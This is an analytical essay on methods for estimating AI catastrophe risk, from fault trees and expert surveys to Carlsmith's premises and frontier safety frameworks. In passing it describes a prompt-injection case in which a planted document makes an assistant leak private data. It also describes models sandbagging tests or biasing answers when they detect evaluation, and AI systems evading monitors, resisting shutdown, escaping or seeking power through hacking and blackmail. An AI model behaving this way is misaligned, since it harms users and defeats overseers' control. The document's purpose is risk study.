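If the hospital keeps offline copies, so that attackers destroy the backups only 5% of the time, the expected loss with AI falls from $300 million to $60 million, which is less than the hospital was losing before AI. A developer who screened customers well enough to bring the number of attacks back to 20, without making them less effective, would reduce the expected loss by only $100 million. The offline copies would have been worth having even without AI, since they would have cut the loss to $20 million.

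These estimates can be tested against events, but only slowly. The chance that all 30 attacks in a year will fail is 21% if the success rate is 5%, and 55% if it is 2%. A year with no successful attacks would therefore favour the lower rate by only about two and a half to one. Ten similar networks would give a better test, because 300 attacks in a year should produce about 15 successes at the higher rate and six at the lower.

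None of this amounts to a catastrophe, even by California's threshold, but an average can obscure a rare catastrophe. If one successful attack in a thousand spread to hospitals across the country and cost $100 billion, the average cost of a success would rise by $100 million, and the chance of such an event would be about 0.15% a year. The decision to halt a model might depend on that rare case, and we can learn almost nothing about it from records of ordinary attacks. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates such risks, because they ask experts for a range around the average rather than the full spread of outcomes. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

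### Fault trees, event trees and their successors

Analysts have several ways of turning such steps into an estimate. The methods differ in what the analyst must supply.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One harm, its possible causes and a probability for each | The chance of that harm, and the combinations of causes that produce it | Causes that nobody listed |
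| Event tree | One starting event, and the chance that each defence fails | A set of outcomes with their probabilities | Branches that nobody drew |
| Risk assessment adapted to AI (Wisakanto and colleagues) | A survey of what the system can do, know and reach, with broad estimates | A report card of risk levels | Bands too wide to show a moderate effect |
| Scenario-based estimation (Murray and colleagues) | Selected scenarios, past records, test scores and expert estimates | A range for yearly harm, with and without AI | Scenarios unlike anything in the past |
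| Bayesian network | Events, the links between them and conditional probabilities | Probabilities that change as evidence arrives | Feedback loops, and too many numbers to estimate |

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. For a reactor, the analyst might begin with damage to the core, ask what would have to go wrong to cause it, and continue until the causes are small enough to estimate. An event tree works forwards from a first mishap, such as a loss of coolant, to everything that might follow. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of the two methods to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

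A fault tree combines causes at gates. At an AND gate, every cause has to occur, so the probabilities multiply, as they did for the three steps of the hospital attack. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough. If the causes are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), with another factor for each additional cause. Getting into the hospital network could be an OR gate. Suppose attackers can use a deceptive email, which works 25% of the time, or an unpatched server, which works 20% of the time. Their chance of getting in is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8, or 40%. If AI raises the email's success rate to 37.5% and doesn't affect the server's, the chance of getting in rises to 50%.

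An event tree for the same hospital might begin when a nurse opens an infected attachment. At each branch a defence either works or fails, and the outcomes range from a cleaned laptop to a week without patient records. The tree gives the hospital more to plan with than the probability of a single disaster would.

Both trees require the analyst to list the failures beforehand. Wisakanto and colleagues explain why this is harder for AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts that fail in known ways. Further training can also change the network's behaviour. Unlike a faulty valve, a capable system may look for ways around its safeguards and find failure paths that its designers did not list. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own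 logic during operation.

The trees still work reasonably well outside the model, where hospital backups, locks and email filters fail in ordinary ways. Most of the later steps in a misuse pathway happen there, so analysts can use the old methods for much of the pathway.

### Adapting risk assessment to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues keep the forward and backward tracing but add a systematic search for things to trace. Assessors examine what the system can do, which dangerous subjects its knowledge covers, what it can reach, and which parts of society or nature it could harm. For each item, they ask what would become possible if it were as strong as it could plausibly be and everything else stayed the same. They then examine pairs of items, because two features that look harmless separately may be dangerous together.

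Each pathway runs from a feature of the system, through intermediate events, to a harm. In one example, an AI assistant can add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. Later the assistant retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and forwards private data to someone who shouldn't have it.

Assessors place each outcome on a six-level scale of severity and a nine-level scale of likelihood instead of giving exact probabilities. The lowest likelihood level is for events rarer than one in a trillion. A table converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. If a team still disagrees after comparing reasons, it uses the highest estimate it considers well justified. The report card shows the worst scenario in each group so that milder ones don't lower the reported risk.

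The wide bands suit events without precedent, for which a figure like 3.7% would be false precision. They are less suited to measuring how much AI adds to an existing danger. The expected loss in the hospital example rose less than fourfold, a change that could easily fall within a single tenfold band. Reporting the worst scenario also makes ten equally bad routes look no worse than one. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". They released their workbook as an early version that users had only begun to test.

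### Estimating one scenario at a time

Murray and colleagues instead study a few scenarios closely. They combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 possibilities for cybercrime, and choose a representative few based on history and plausibility. For each, they estimate the baseline from past incidents and ask an expert in the field to review it. To check whether one reviewer was paying attention, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with their supporting reasons. He objected to all three, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the other nine were right.

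The next task is to estimate uplift, or how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a step. Analysts choose a standard test, arrange its tasks by difficulty and ask experts to imagine an AI that can solve everything up to a certain task but little beyond it. The experts estimate how likely a criminal group with that AI would be to develop this kind of malware. They do this for about five levels of difficulty, discuss their answers and revise them. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. Analysts then fill in the values between the levels, which lets them turn a new model's test score into an estimate without consulting the experts again.

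A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the loss each time. The resulting distribution of losses gives, for example, the chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

A risk estimate can be too low if the model leaves out routes to harm. Analysts often add a "leak" term, a small allowance for causes they didn't include, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. A 1% leak in the hospital example would raise the success rate from 5% to just under 6%, and the expected loss by $57 million. Their choice of scenarios also favours attacks that resemble past ones. They expect new kinds, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading program, to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That assumption may have been reasonable for the year ahead, but it is a poor basis for a treaty meant to last decades.

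This method does offer a way to be proved wrong, which Barnett and colleagues could not find in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistently measured yearly losses don't change, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model. They also want to publish predictions before uplift experiments begin. One of their models already predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI systems have nearly mastered BountyBench, a hacking test, and they think security firms could detect the rise.

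### Bayesian networks

Multiplying the probabilities of steps as if they were independent gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the rest succeed at each 10% of the time. Each step then works 50% of the time on average, so treating the steps as independent gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The correct figure is 41%, because most attackers who get past one step are skilled and therefore likely to get past the other.

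A Bayesian network handles this by representing events as points, with arrows showing which affect which. Here an arrow would run from "skilled attacker" to each step. Analysts can also update the probabilities as evidence arrives. Once an attacker has completed one step, the probability that he is skilled rises from 50% to 90%, and his chance of completing the other rises from 50% to 82%.

Shared causes matter more with AI because the same model may help at every step. Jackson and colleagues expect a system that is good at writing malware to also be good at avoiding detection. They describe an earlier proposal, by some of the same researchers, for a network that estimates whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that calls for an audit or a pause. The network would include defences as well as attacks, so a regulator could see whether a new safeguard had brought the risk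 back below the threshold.

A Bayesian network can require many probability estimates. If an event depends on three yes-or-no causes, analysts have to estimate its probability for each of eight combinations. With ten causes, there are 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't show defenders responding to attackers who then change their methods. Analysts can work around this by adding a copy of the events for each period, but each copy needs more estimates.

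Murray and colleagues combine their own estimates in a Bayesian network that contains small fault and event trees. They left out many possible links to keep the calculation manageable. For instance, their model doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although more people would presumably try if attacks succeeded more often.

### What the modellers have not solved

Jackson and colleagues compiled their open problems from a workshop of 22 experts and their own later analysis. The researchers who led the work on both AI methods described above helped write the paper. Much of the criticism therefore comes from people who build these models. They know the weaknesses well, but they have an interest in believing more research will fix them.

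Nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail. Workshop participants concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. This is a serious problem for a safety case, but it may not matter much for a risk case, because if the risk from the listed routes already exceeds the threshold, adding the missing ones can only raise the total. That holds only if the estimates for the listed routes aren't too high.

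Risk estimates rely on expert judgement where data are missing. Benchmarks can show that a model has an ability, but not how often people will use it or how much damage they'll do. Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biology, and a single scenario can take up to a month of their part-time work. Some researchers therefore use language models to simulate the experts. In tests reported by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. This is some evidence for the simulation, but it also means that the two human groups didn't agree with each other.

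Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognize that they are being evaluated, and that their answers could then be strategically biased. They would combine simulated estimates with human oversight, which brings back some of the human effort that the simulation was supposed to save.

The baseline is also getting harder to establish. As criminals adopt AI in ways that investigators can't see, researchers will have fewer attacks from which to learn what happens without it. They may then have to measure uplift by recruiting people and giving only some of them access to a model.

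Validation is a harder problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes these models describe haven't happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose. Researchers can still check parts of a model, for instance by comparing its estimate for one step with the results of a controlled trial. They can also vary the uncertain inputs and see whether the conclusion changes. Workshop participants favoured using several models built on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but both show that offline backups would help more than better email filters. A hospital could act on that, but a pause that begins at a particular level of risk would need a reliable estimate of the risk itself.

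Somebody also has to keep the risk models current, since attackers change their methods and developers release new systems. Participants generally wanted new evidence, not just a fixed schedule, to prompt revisions. Such evidence might be a much more capable AI model or an unfamiliar kind of attack. They worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up. If nobody revised the risk case that led to a pause, there would be no good way to decide when the pause should end.

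Some participants thought developers should write at least the basic risk models and outsiders should check them with independent information. The same organisation shouldn't both advise a developer and audit it. Detailed scenarios might help attackers, so Jackson and colleagues suggest showing the specifics only to trusted technical bodies and giving legal protection to people who report a danger before there is a fix. Participants also considered an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together many independent models. But they noted that governments with an interest in low estimates have pressured the panel, and AI companies and their governments would have similar motives.

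### Why loss of control is harder to model

In the hospital example, the analyst could start from past attacks and subtract the loss that would have occurred anyway. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control has no such baseline. Without an AI system there is nothing to lose control of, so the whole risk counts as added risk, but the analyst has no history on which to base the estimate.

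It is also unclear what to count. Criminal attacks are counted per year, but an AI system might run for months before trying to escape, or try many times in an afternoon. A developer could count the hours its agents run and the times its monitors catch one exceeding its permissions. This would be a useful start, but it would omit the attempts the monitors missed, which matter most.

Cyber analysts can draw the steps of a threat model from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers use. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control, and there is none for biological or chemical weapons either. But Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks helps put an upper limit on the present risk. The absence of an AI takeover is less informative, because systems capable of one may not exist yet.

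The system might also mislead the people assessing it. A model that deliberately does badly on tests could make a misuse estimate too low as well, but in a loss-of-control case the deception may be part of how control is lost. Murray and colleagues observe that such underperformance would lower the estimates in all their scenarios at once. They expect that, if they included it explicitly, its probability would outweigh every other input.

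Feedback also matters more. If AI systems help build their successors, the capability at the start of the pathway depends on what happened further along it, and a standard Bayesian network can't represent that loop. An analyst could model each generation separately, but would have to estimate how much better each one is than the last, which people already disagree about in debates over runaway self-improvement.

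Controlled trials help least with the final steps. Researchers can give volunteers a model and measure whether it makes them better hackers, but they can't run a controlled trial of societies losing control of AI. A careful risk case for loss of control would give test figures for the early steps, such as evading a monitor or resisting a shutdown, and would label its estimates for the later ones as judgement. Carlsmith's report multiplies his own probabilities for each premise, so it rests almost entirely on judgement.

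## Attempts to put probabilities on the whole argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the fullest of the early attempts. It splits the argument that misaligned AI will end in catastrophe into six premises and puts a probability on each. The probabilities are Carlsmith's judgements, but he states them openly, so other people can dispute each one.

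The systems he had in mind outperform the best people at some work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The premises cover events up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
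|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some released systems will seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
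| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He left the old figures for the premises in place, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 60% more than doubles the product, to 11.6%, and lowering both to 20% cuts it to 1.3%. Raising the first two premises to 95% each, on the grounds that companies were already selling AI agents in 2026, gives 8.9% if the others stay the same. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He added that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

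His reasons for doubting each premise are more useful than the figures. Companies may do most of their work with collections of specialised programs that don't plan, which would make premise 2 false. Training that punishes visible power-seeking may work well, and tests may catch much of what is left unless the system hides it. He also expects a good number of smaller failures before any trillion-dollar one, which would give people time to respond.

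Premise 5 is a much bigger step than it may look. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith thinks disasters on that scale could lead to recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans. He points to the retreat from nuclear power after its accidents, and to the general refusal to clone humans. But he also says the response could fail, because capabilities might rise too quickly for anyone to learn from the accidents, or a system might behave well for years after release while rebellion isn't yet worth the risk.

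Carlsmith partly supplies the mechanism that critics ask for. He lists ways a system could gain power, including hacking, stealing or earning money, renting computers, hiring or blackmailing people, and manipulating politics. He also notes some of the obstacles. Getting more chips, for example, might require a factory that costs billions of dollars. But he doesn't arrange these means into a risk pathway that a defender could follow from start to finish.

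People disagree about whether six multiplied judgements amount to a model. When Cowen asked for a model in 2023, some people defended chains like Carlsmith's. They proposed using technical models for the technical steps and experts or war games for the political ones, as people do when they estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan. Others answered that an economist would want to see what laboratories, AI systems, regulators and thieves each have an incentive to do, and wouldn't accept a survey of opinions instead. The second group probably understood Cowen better, but the first had a more practical plan for premise 5, for which nobody has an equation.

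The premises are also hard to test. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers would live to see whether he was right, but he concedes that the wording is too loose for a prediction market. The clearest marker is premise 4's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, and even the botnet Amodei fears would fall short of it, at hundreds of billions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, including that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which researchers can now test for.

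### Too low or too high?

Carlsmith mentions several ways in which multiplying the premises' probabilities could give too low an answer. One is that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If each of an argument's ten steps has a 99% probability, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but someone who never goes above 90% for a single step will get at most 35%. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true. Anyone estimating premise 5 has to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage on their own initiative, and in that world the next step would seem more plausible than it does today. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

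The premises also leave out some routes to catastrophe. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, or release one by accident, and a system without all three of Carlsmith's properties might still seek power. A reader of the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that Carlsmith treats the risk from scenarios that satisfy all six premises as roughly the whole risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith calls the figure he gets by multiplying the premises' probabilities a lower bound for this reason, but would add only a percentage point or two for the omitted scenarios. His figure also excludes misuse and is not meant to cover every danger from AI.

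To test whether the number of premises affected his estimate, he compressed the six into three, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak, because he already knew his earlier estimate and says he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

The opposite objection is that the six premises may really be one piece of evidence rather than six. Premises 3, 4 and 5 all depend heavily on how readily capable systems seek power and how well people deal with it. Someone who overestimates that danger will set all three too high, and lowering each by a quarter reduces the total from 5.1% to 2.2%. They could also underestimate it, and raising each by a quarter gives 10%. Conditional probabilities account for links between the events, but they can't correct an error shared by the estimates.

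Carlsmith suspects that at least one influence pushes his probability estimate upward. The people he talks to most about these questions, many of them friends and colleagues, already worry about them. He also has a general sense that such specific visions of the future tend to be wrong.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had put his own numbers into the argument without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%, and attributed the difference from Carlsmith's estimate mainly to his own greater optimism about possible remedies. He called the gap tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but Shah and Carlsmith work in the same small field and have read much of the same material, so Shah's figure adds less than an independent estimate would.

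### Four ways to survive

People naturally point out that stories of AI destroying humanity are speculative. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask how humanity could survive. They want people who dismiss the risk to say which of four survival stories they are relying on, and how that story deals with the problems it faces.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | What stands in the way |
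|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity | AI may help to improve AI; millions of systems at merely human level could be enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful | Little agreement about the danger; large profits; each developer fears its rivals will carry on |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | Competition for resources and control; developers will keep replacing AI that merely leaves people alone |
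| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable the systems that would | Every safeguard can fail; each new capability may get ahead of the safeguards |

The cultural plateau is the story that supporters of a permanent pause hope for. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier causes, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the airship and Three Mile Island set back nuclear power in the United States. But small accidents rarely lead to bans, and accidents large enough to cause one are less likely. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and nobody has banned everything that causes it. To show how far governments were from a ban, they quote an earlier interview in which Amodei said there was no "clear and present danger". By September 2026 he was citing an accident, the Hugging Face breach, as a reason to slow down, though he did not go as far as supporting a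 ban.

They conclude, uncomfortably for safety researchers, that preventing a medium-sized accident may also prevent the ban that would have followed it, and so leave people exposed to something worse ten years later. They don't conclude that anyone should let accidents happen, but they want researchers to plan how to use accidents and near-misses to win a ban.

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of the four stories fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If every story has a 50% chance of working, the result is 6.25%. It is about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Someone who has most faith in alignment, and gives the stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in the order of the table, gets 21.6%. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%, and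 report a range of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316.

They conclude, mainly from a short calculation, that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then to keep the chance of destruction under 5%, one must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of saving it if the plateaus don't. They call that quite a strong attitude, but someone who has watched developers correct several generations of models might not find it excessive.

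Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity could survive AI and Carlsmith asks how disaster could happen, but both estimate the chance of disaster by multiplying the chances of several failures. Carlsmith's premises 1 and 2 describe AI progress failing to plateau, 3 and 4 mostly describe alignment failing, and 5 describes a failure to correct what went wrong. Adding another failure to either list lowers the estimate. A fifth survival story with a 50% chance would bring the moderate estimate down from 6.25% to 3.1%, below the 5% that Cappelen and colleagues propose. They mention candidates, such as rival AI systems that hold each other in check, but treat them as special cases of the existing four stories.

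The two results near 5% also estimate different things. Carlsmith's covers the period to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years. Even a yearly risk of one in a thousand, which adds up to about 4% by 2070, reaches 86% over 2,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues also exclude a future in which AI holds political control but people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives, which Carlsmith could count as a catastrophe.

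The survival stories are useful to someone deciding what to do about the risk, because each points to different work, such as treaties for one and monitoring tools for another. They contain less of a mechanism than Carlsmith's report, since they focus on how defences fail, with little on how an AI would then destroy anyone. The probabilities are illustrative. The forecast spans thousands of years, so nobody alive today will see it confirmed or refuted, although a lasting worldwide ban or a clear end to progress would support one of the stories.

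### AI 2027, a forecast with dates

AI 2027 specifies the threat differently, by describing month by month how AI might develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with Alexander and three others in April 2025. In the scenario, an AI is a better programmer than any human by early 2027. Automated research then speeds up progress until, in one of the two endings, a superintelligence kills nearly everyone. Like any long story, the scenario is very unlikely to come true in detail, but readers can compare its early chapters with events long before the date of its ending.

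AI 2027 takes its dates from a separate timeline model, which the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized at length in 2025. Much of the dispute concerns the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, then 0.81T, and the endless series adds up to T/(1 − 0.9), or 10T. With a first doubling of five months, AI would therefore be able to do tasks of unlimited length after 50 months, whether it started with tasks of one second or one day. Titotal objected that the choice of curve largely determined the result, and that the forecasters had given little evidence for it.

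The authors accepted only some of the criticisms. Cowen called the critique excellent and said the authors should have submitted the model to a journal. Defenders answered that AI moves too fast for journals, but reviewers would probably have asked about that curve before so many people had read the forecast. Few readers have time to check pages of supplementary modelling, and some will assume from its existence that somebody else has checked it.

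In early 2026 the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the AI programmer that appears in the scenario in March 2027 would arrive about a year later. This is a respectable result for a forecast that many people had considered absurd, though the forecasters did the grading themselves.

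The grades are evidence about the speed of AI progress, but they provide very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would want to kill people or could do it with the germs and drones of the final chapter, because nothing in the first year of the scenario depends on that. Somebody could accept every grade and still agree with Pinker about the ending. Of these works, AI 2027 offers the most complete mechanism and, for its early steps, the best test. It models when AI will become very capable, but not how likely a very capable AI is to cause a catastrophe.

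### What expert surveys measure

Newspapers quote surveys more often than any of these arguments. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported this as the chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity, which leaves out disempowerment.

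AI Impacts asked other respondents a narrower question, about the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, higher than for the broader question. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording must have affected the answers. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The researchers who ran the survey cautioned that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

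Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) chose their questions more carefully in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT survey of 272 experts. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of 24 risks, experts rated the severity of only those within their expertise. For each one, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, between late 2025 and late 2030.

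They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices without adding safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The results below are average chances of a catastrophic outcome, with 95% intervals for the first scenario.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
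|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. Even with mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable.

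These numbers are startling partly because the survey counts $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, even without a million deaths. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, would pass that financial threshold. The threshold in Carlsmith's premise 4 is ten times higher. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless summed up the highest figures as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". An expert who expected a ruinous cyberattack with no deaths would have contributed to that figure. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

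The categories overlap too. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could come under dangerous capabilities or under weapons, and competition between developers is a cause of harm more than a harm. It would be a mistake to combine the 24 figures as if they were independent, which would make at least one catastrophe look almost certain. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one would happen, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

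They acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the percentages summarise what experts believe, and two experts who give the same number may have pictured different causal pathways. Suppose one expert gives 20% because she expects terrorists to make a virus with a chatbot's help, and another gives 20% because he expects an AI to copy itself and attack power grids. Their average is 20%, but they don't agree that either pathway has that probability, and each may find the other's implausible. If laboratories then begin to screen every order for DNA, the first expert's estimate should fall and the second's should stay the same. A government couldn't learn this from the average, however many experts contributed to it, because a surveyed probability doesn't include the actor, steps and defences that a threat model would specify.

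The comparison between scenarios has the same weakness. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short to avoid anchoring the experts to numbers that might mean little to them, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The nine-point fall for weapons and cyberattacks shows that the experts think something would help. A regulator deciding whether to support better monitoring or slower releases would have to consult the experts' written reasons, and the published quotations are mostly a sentence or two long.

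The survey's estimates can be checked in late 2030. The panel put 18 risks at 10% or more and another six at 5% or more under business as usual. Whether or not the risks are linked, these figures add up to at least two expected catastrophes by then, though a single event might count under several headings. If none has happened, the panel was probably too pessimistic. But the risks could be so closely linked that several catastrophes happen together or none happen at all, and companies may by then have added safeguards that business as usual leaves out.

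## How specific the developers' published threat models are

The leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks describe who might misuse a model and what it would have to be able to do, but rarely how likely any of this is. The experts in the MIT survey, by contrast, gave probabilities without the actors and steps behind them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, of which nine set capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development.

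To write a framework, a developer first describes how a model could help to cause a disaster. The developer then works out what level of ability the model would need, chooses tests for it, and lists the safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches that level. Analysts can start from the disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work backwards, or start from a model's abilities and work forwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) recommends doing both. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

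### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger, and pairs each level with a risk and a safeguard. A model has since reached the framework's threshold for the most dangerous hacking abilities.

The risk at the Critical level is that somebody acting alone could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. A model reaches this level if, given the right tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

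OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, describes how the company tests for such levels. OpenAI first sets the scores that would cause concern, then runs quick tests. These can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI then consults outside experts and asks specialists to try to draw out the dangerous behaviour. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule that out.

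For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard when it published the framework in April 2025.

In August 2026 OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, based on expert assessments and a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. Astra met the Critical threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published the definition, although the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described the threshold as sounding extremely high.

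The threshold was therefore specific enough for OpenAI to apply it to a real model and announce an unwelcome result. It is much less complete as a risk case. OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many" or how well defended they must be. Its pathway also stops at the break-in. OpenAI did not explain which industrial systems the attacker would choose, how hacking them would kill people, or how far defenders could protect themselves by using the same model to find and fix the flaws first. Nor did it estimate how many people would try. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

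### What four developers specify

The table compares four developers on the parts of a risk case that critics most often ask for. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta follow the wording that METR and the Frontier Model Forum collected in 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No general figure; for new chemical or biological weapons, consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 | "Severe scale", with no figure in the threshold | Named outcomes, such as the spread of known weapons to less skilled attackers |
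| Steps to the harm | A sentence or two for each risk | Stages of making a new weapon, from design to release | Thresholds refer to "reference scenarios" without describing them | Short numbered scenarios, such as a small group that can reliably carry out complex laboratory work |
| Baseline | For weapons, the tools available in 2021 | For new weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | A world without generative AI | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
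| Probability | None in the thresholds | None in the thresholds | Refers to "expected harm" but gives no figure | None in the thresholds |

Even one company may use two definitions of harm. OpenAI's document for regulators uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people would meet that definition but fall well short of the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, without setting a numerical threshold.

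The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is probably the most complete of these published thresholds. In the version METR compared, the actor was a moderately resourced state programme, and the model had to "substantially uplift" its work. The actor is now a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The team lacks a specialist it needs, one of a few hundred leading experts, and the model fills that role. With the model's help, the team can design the weapon, check that it works, prepare it for use and release it. Anthropic also specifies the size of the harm and the baseline year.

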